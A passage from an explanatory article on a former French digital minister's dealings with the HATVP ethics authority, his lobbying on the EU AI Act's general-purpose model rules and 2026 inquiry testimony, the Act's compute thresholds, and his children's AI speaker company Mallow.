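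The HATVP has also confirmed to Electron Libre that it opened a file on him. No outcome appears to be public. The authority does not normally announce that it has referred a case to prosecutors, so it may have closed O's file, referred it or left it open. *Réponse de M. Jean Maïa au questionnaire*, Maïa's written answers to MPs in February 2026, explains that once the courts have a case, publicity is a matter for them. Maïa counted 410 referrals since the authority's creation. A large share of the 63 made since he took over in 2025 concerned people who had failed to file a declaration.

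Latombe raised the matter on 18 February 2026, when the law committee of the Assemblée nationale was considering Maïa for a new term. He did not name O or Mistral, but described a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in and adviser to a well-known French AI company, and who lobbied for it in Brussels. Latombe used the present tense, although O later said he had stopped advising Mistral two years earlier. Latombe noted that press reports had made the HATVP's decisions look too permissive, and asked whether the rules suited a new and strategic industry in which inside information could be so useful.

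Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce its conditions, and that a new inspection plan was meant to help. He did not say that O had broken any condition, and he declined to judge whether the law itself was too permissive. Agnès Roblot-Troizier, a law professor whom the committee was considering for the authority's board, got the same question and refused to comment on a file she had not seen.

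Enforcement looks like the weak point. In written answers, Maïa accepted that the authority should monitor conditions more closely, as the national audit office had recommended in 2025, but he ruled out checking all of them with the staff he had. For civil servants who move to the private sector, the HATVP relies mainly on public information, and neither the old employer nor the new one has to answer its questions. A private conversation between an ex-minister and a former colleague would be at least as hard to detect.

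O's fullest public reply came at the inquiry in May 2026. Latombe began by asking him to declare any interest that might influence his evidence. O said that he had co-founded Mistral and had since started another AI company, but did not say whether he still owned Mistral shares. Later, when Cyrielle Chatelain suggested that his views had shifted with his employer, he answered that the parts of the AI Act he objected to had appeared only in September 2023, when he was already at Mistral. He offered to send her quotations to prove that he had been consistent. Nobody at the hearing asked him about the HATVP or what he had paid for his shares.

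## Positions on AI regulation and work since 2024

While advising Mistral, O campaigned against the AI Act's rules for foundation models, which are large models that other companies can build many different products on. The final law calls them general-purpose AI models. They did not fit the Commission's 2021 proposal, which sorted AI by use, because one model could both screen job applicants and filter spam.

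### The 2023 campaign

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require developers of foundation models to reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, document their models and enter them in an EU register, whatever the models were used for. Two weeks later more than 150 executives, from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus, published an open letter opposing the text. They argued that the cost of complying would drive AI companies out of Europe, and asked for broad principles and a specialist regulator instead. O helped organise the letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture fund had just invested in Mistral.

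O warned that year that the law could kill Mistral. More generally, according to a later summary in Sifted, he complained that some of the rules could hold back European AI start-ups. Google can spread the cost of a compliance department over far more revenue than a company with a few dozen staff can.

By November the French government had taken much the same position. France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish a description of each model and follow a code of conduct, with no fines at first. Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of one meeting because the three countries refused to accept binding rules. The December 2023 compromise kept binding rules, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

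O's public part in this is well documented, but his influence on the French position is mostly an inference. The inference is plausible because he had worked for Macron for years and sat on the government's AI committee. But the government had its own reasons to protect Mistral, and Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha, to consider. The campaign also succeeded only in part. Most models ended up with lighter duties than Parliament had voted for, but the law still regulates models themselves, which was O's main objection.

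In February 2024, the month his advisory role ended, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament were angry, because they had heard for months that lighter rules would protect an independent European company.

### What he told the inquiry in May 2026

O made the same argument under oath on 13 May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's transcript. He thought the law should regulate risky uses of AI and companies with enough users to shape a market, but not the technology itself. He borrowed the French engineer Luc Julia's comparison that no law regulates hammers, but hitting someone with one is illegal. O said a powerful model could help Météo-France study clouds or suggest cat videos, and he saw no sense in applying the same rules to both uses because of the model's power.

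Chatelain replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike, whereas platforms' algorithms choose what people see. She added that computing power determines what a developer can do, and that the Digital Services Act (DSA) is stricter with large platforms than with small ones. O was happy with the DSA because it measures a platform's size by its number of users. He said he would accept very strong obligations for AI companies if they were also based on user numbers.

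Her answer about the hammer fits recommendation algorithms better than language models, but there is another reason to regulate models. A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or repair a flaw in the model. If the law covers only how models are used, that company is responsible for problems that only the developer can fix. O's start-up is in this position because it adapts others' models.

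O had little evidence about costs. He said small AI companies spent their time paying lawyers and filling in forms, but when Chatelain asked which articles caused the trouble, he could not remember. He also could not say which rules applied to an AI company with one to ten employees. He was more convincing about overlapping laws. A founder may not know whether the AI Act or the data-protection rules take precedence, and O thought this uncertainty was worse than a strict rule. Chatelain suggested that the EU should change as little as possible, because officials in Brussels had told her the planned rewrite might add to the confusion. O said he did not know whether the proposals were good.

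O objected to parts of the AI Act, but he called the original version very balanced and regretted the planned delay to its rules for high-risk AI. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 to move the start date for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. O also said that companies giving AI tools to children, including his own, should have to follow strict rules, even though this was not good for his business.

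Founders rarely ask for stricter rules on themselves, though this request may burden him less than it seems to. The 2024 Act has no high-risk category for children's products in general. In education, its high-risk rules mainly cover systems that decide admissions, mark work or monitor exams. They cover toys only where safety law requires an outside body to check them. A talking speaker for home use might fall under the toy rules, but not automatically.

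### Money and data centres

O told the inquiry that Europe's first problem was capital. A good start-up can now raise €10 million to €30 million fairly easily, he said, but very few European investors can fund the larger rounds that follow. He cited Yann LeCun, the French AI researcher, whose new company had raised a billion euros within weeks on little more than an idea. O expected it to need €15 billion in its next round and doubted that many European investors could provide that.

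O wanted a single European capital market, and more of France's savings (€6,600 billion in 2025, by his figure) invested in companies instead of property and government bonds. Chatelain thought France's choices had also been a problem, because the state had supported Sorare, a fantasy-football company that later ran into trouble, while the country fell behind on data centres. O replied that nine out of ten new companies fail and that the state should not try to pick the one that succeeds.

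Mistral's next funding round fits his account quite well. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion, a European record, in a round led by South Korea's Samsung (Journal du Net, *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros*, 2026). Its shareholders also include American and Gulf investors (Boero, *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, 2026). The largest French AI company could raise the money, but it had to look for much of it outside Europe.

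In June 2025, O told senators at an inquiry on public procurement that he worried the European Commission might subsidise data centres in Europe that did not belong to European companies. When Chatelain asked in 2026 whether this still concerned him, O answered that electricity grid connections were scarce and that Europe should divide them between American data centres and its own companies. He also wanted to reserve some public contracts for European suppliers. He was therefore willing for the state to favour European companies as a group, as long as it did not choose among them.

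### Who the computing threshold reaches

The heavier duties depend on a number. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters.

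Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. Mistral Large 4, announced in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Each token therefore takes about 294 billion operations (6 × 49 billion), and the model would cross the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. Some developers have reported using roughly that many for their large models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that an earlier model, Mistral Large 2, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a Mistral model probably crossed the threshold in 2024.

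Small models fall far below the threshold. *Une nouvelle IA française (qui n’est pas de Mistral) arrive* (Rakt, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that the French cloud company OVHcloud launched in November 2026. Even if the model used all its parameters for every token, OVHcloud would have to train it on about 240 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

Training costs also indicate who is affected. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. This covers only the final training run, not staff, data or failed experiments. A start-up that had raised the €10 million to €30 million O mentioned would have to spend most or all of it on a single model.

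The threshold currently burdens few small companies, and O said it was not a problem for Mistral. His argument about the future was stronger, because if powerful models become easier to train, as he expected, a fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller developers. The Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to keep pace with advances in training.

The lighter duties apply to much smaller models. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 training operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. A model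 that uses 7 billion parameters for every token passes that after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. A small laboratory could easily train such a model, so O's complaint about paperwork applies better to these duties.

Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must also test for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies that only adapt an existing model normally take on a developer's duties if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. O's start-up is very unlikely to use that much.

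### Three claims from the hearing

O wrongly told Chatelain that a developer has to request authorisation once training a model takes a certain amount of computing power. The developer only has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and it does not need permission to release the model. The Commission can later restrict a dangerous model or order it off the market, but notification can't delay launches the way a licence could, which weakens O's argument that the rule obstructs innovation.

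He also said that the parts of the Act he had publicly objected to appeared in September 2023. That is roughly right for the computing threshold, which negotiators discussed that autumn and settled in December, but wrong for the rules on general-purpose models. The governments' common text of December 2022 already provided for applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, once the Commission had worked out how. Parliament added its own rules in June 2023, and the letter O helped organise criticised them that same month.

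His account of the rules' origin has the same problem. He said the Commission woke up after "Elon Musk's letter", apparently the March 2023 call for a pause in training the largest models, which Musk signed. The governments' text came three months before the letter.

His third claim, that his positions had not changed by one iota, is better supported. As a minister he already wanted strict rules for the largest platforms and thought that building companies mattered more to sovereignty than regulation did. In October 2020, while he was in charge of digital affairs, France joined thirteen other EU countries in a paper that favoured voluntary labels and self-regulation for much of AI. The paper gives the governments' view, not necessarily O's, but it makes it hard to argue that he began to favour light regulation only after joining Mistral.

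His earlier and later views on foundation models offer little to compare, because hardly anyone in politics was discussing the models before he left office. The French presidency's May 2022 draft on general-purpose AI does not show his own view. His tone on regulation has changed more clearly. In 2020 he complained that competition cases took years and wanted rules set in advance. In 2026 he said that if regulators had fixed the rules of aviation before anyone had built an aeroplane, there would have been no aeroplanes. He could reasonably answer that the platforms had already shown their power by 2020, whereas AI start-ups had not.

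### Board seats and a new company

O went back to the HATVP twice in 2024. In June he asked to join the board of Solocal, which runs the French online directory PagesJaunes and sells digital marketing to small businesses. The authority agreed in its *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024). O had certified that he had not supervised Solocal or taken part in decisions about it as a minister, which made this case very different from the Atos case. As in 2022, he faced limits on contacting his former departments and colleagues.

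At the end of July he sought approval to become chairman and chief executive of a planned company that would sell educational products and apps, and in which he would own 49.5%. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) approved this too. The reasoning and conditions were much the same as for his consulting company, and the ban on dealing with his former departments also ended in May 2025.

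In its second ruling, the HATVP also had to consider whether a foreign power or organisation might use O to influence French policy. This test has applied to ex-ministers since July 2024 and did not exist when he applied to join Solocal. The HATVP found no such risk, based on what O had told it.

Two profiles list further positions, but neither is a strong source. The Org, a website of company organisation charts, lists him as a board member of Artefact, a data and AI consultancy, but gives no start date. The Big Whale, a news site on digital finance, lists the Solocal seat and a place on the strategic committee of La Plateforme_, a non-profit organisation in Marseille. It also still lists him as a "co-founding advisor" at Mistral, although he stopped advising the company in February 2024. No public source confirms whether he still owns Mistral shares.

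### Mallow

The education company began as The Marshmallow Project and now sells its product as Mallow. O founded it with four others. Flore Cousin, who came from the French payments company Alma, became chief operating officer, and the other three took advisory roles. One of them, Frédéric Potter, had founded the electronics company Withings.

In November 2024 Sifted reported that the company was raising €10 million from investors including the US firm General Catalyst and London-based Balderton. General Catalyst had by then merged with the fund of Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, O's partner in the 2023 letter. The French fund daphni also invested that year. Daphni's page *The Marshmallow Project* lists 16 employees at the company, and O told the inquiry in May 2026 that it had about thirty. He said it sold directly to parents, not to schools.

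Its first product is a screenless speaker for children aged four to ten. It has been on sale since September 2026 for €119.99, and further characters cost €19.99 each, according to *J'ai testé Mallow* (Sutton, 2026). The child starts a story by putting a magnetic figurine on top, then answers questions aloud to decide what happens. Children's authors write the plots, and the AI works out what the child has said and adapts the choices, so it has much less room than a general chatbot to invent something unsuitable. The microphone is on only during play. Sutton found the speech recognition faultless, but she tested it with one four-year-old, and her article links to a shop.

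Mallow seems to have changed its mind about how close children should get to its AI characters. daphni's *Marshmallow Project* describes the company's mission as building "safe and empathetic voice-based AI companions". But in an interview published around the launch, *Et si l’IA était enfin pensée pour les enfants ?*, O said that Mallow had chosen not to make imaginary friends. If a child calls a character their best friend, the character replies that it is imaginary. This is a sensible precaution with four-year-olds, but it is very different from the companionship daphni describes.

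In the same interview, O said that Mallow was 10 to 100 times safer than other products on the market. He mentioned tests with more than 300 children over about 6,000 sessions, which are too few to support such a precise claim about rare failures. Even if nothing had gone wrong in any session, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 2,000, at the 95% confidence level. Mallow may also have run automated tests, but O gave no figures for them and did not name the products he was comparing it with. He called for a special certification for children's AI, which would let someone other than the manufacturer check its safety.
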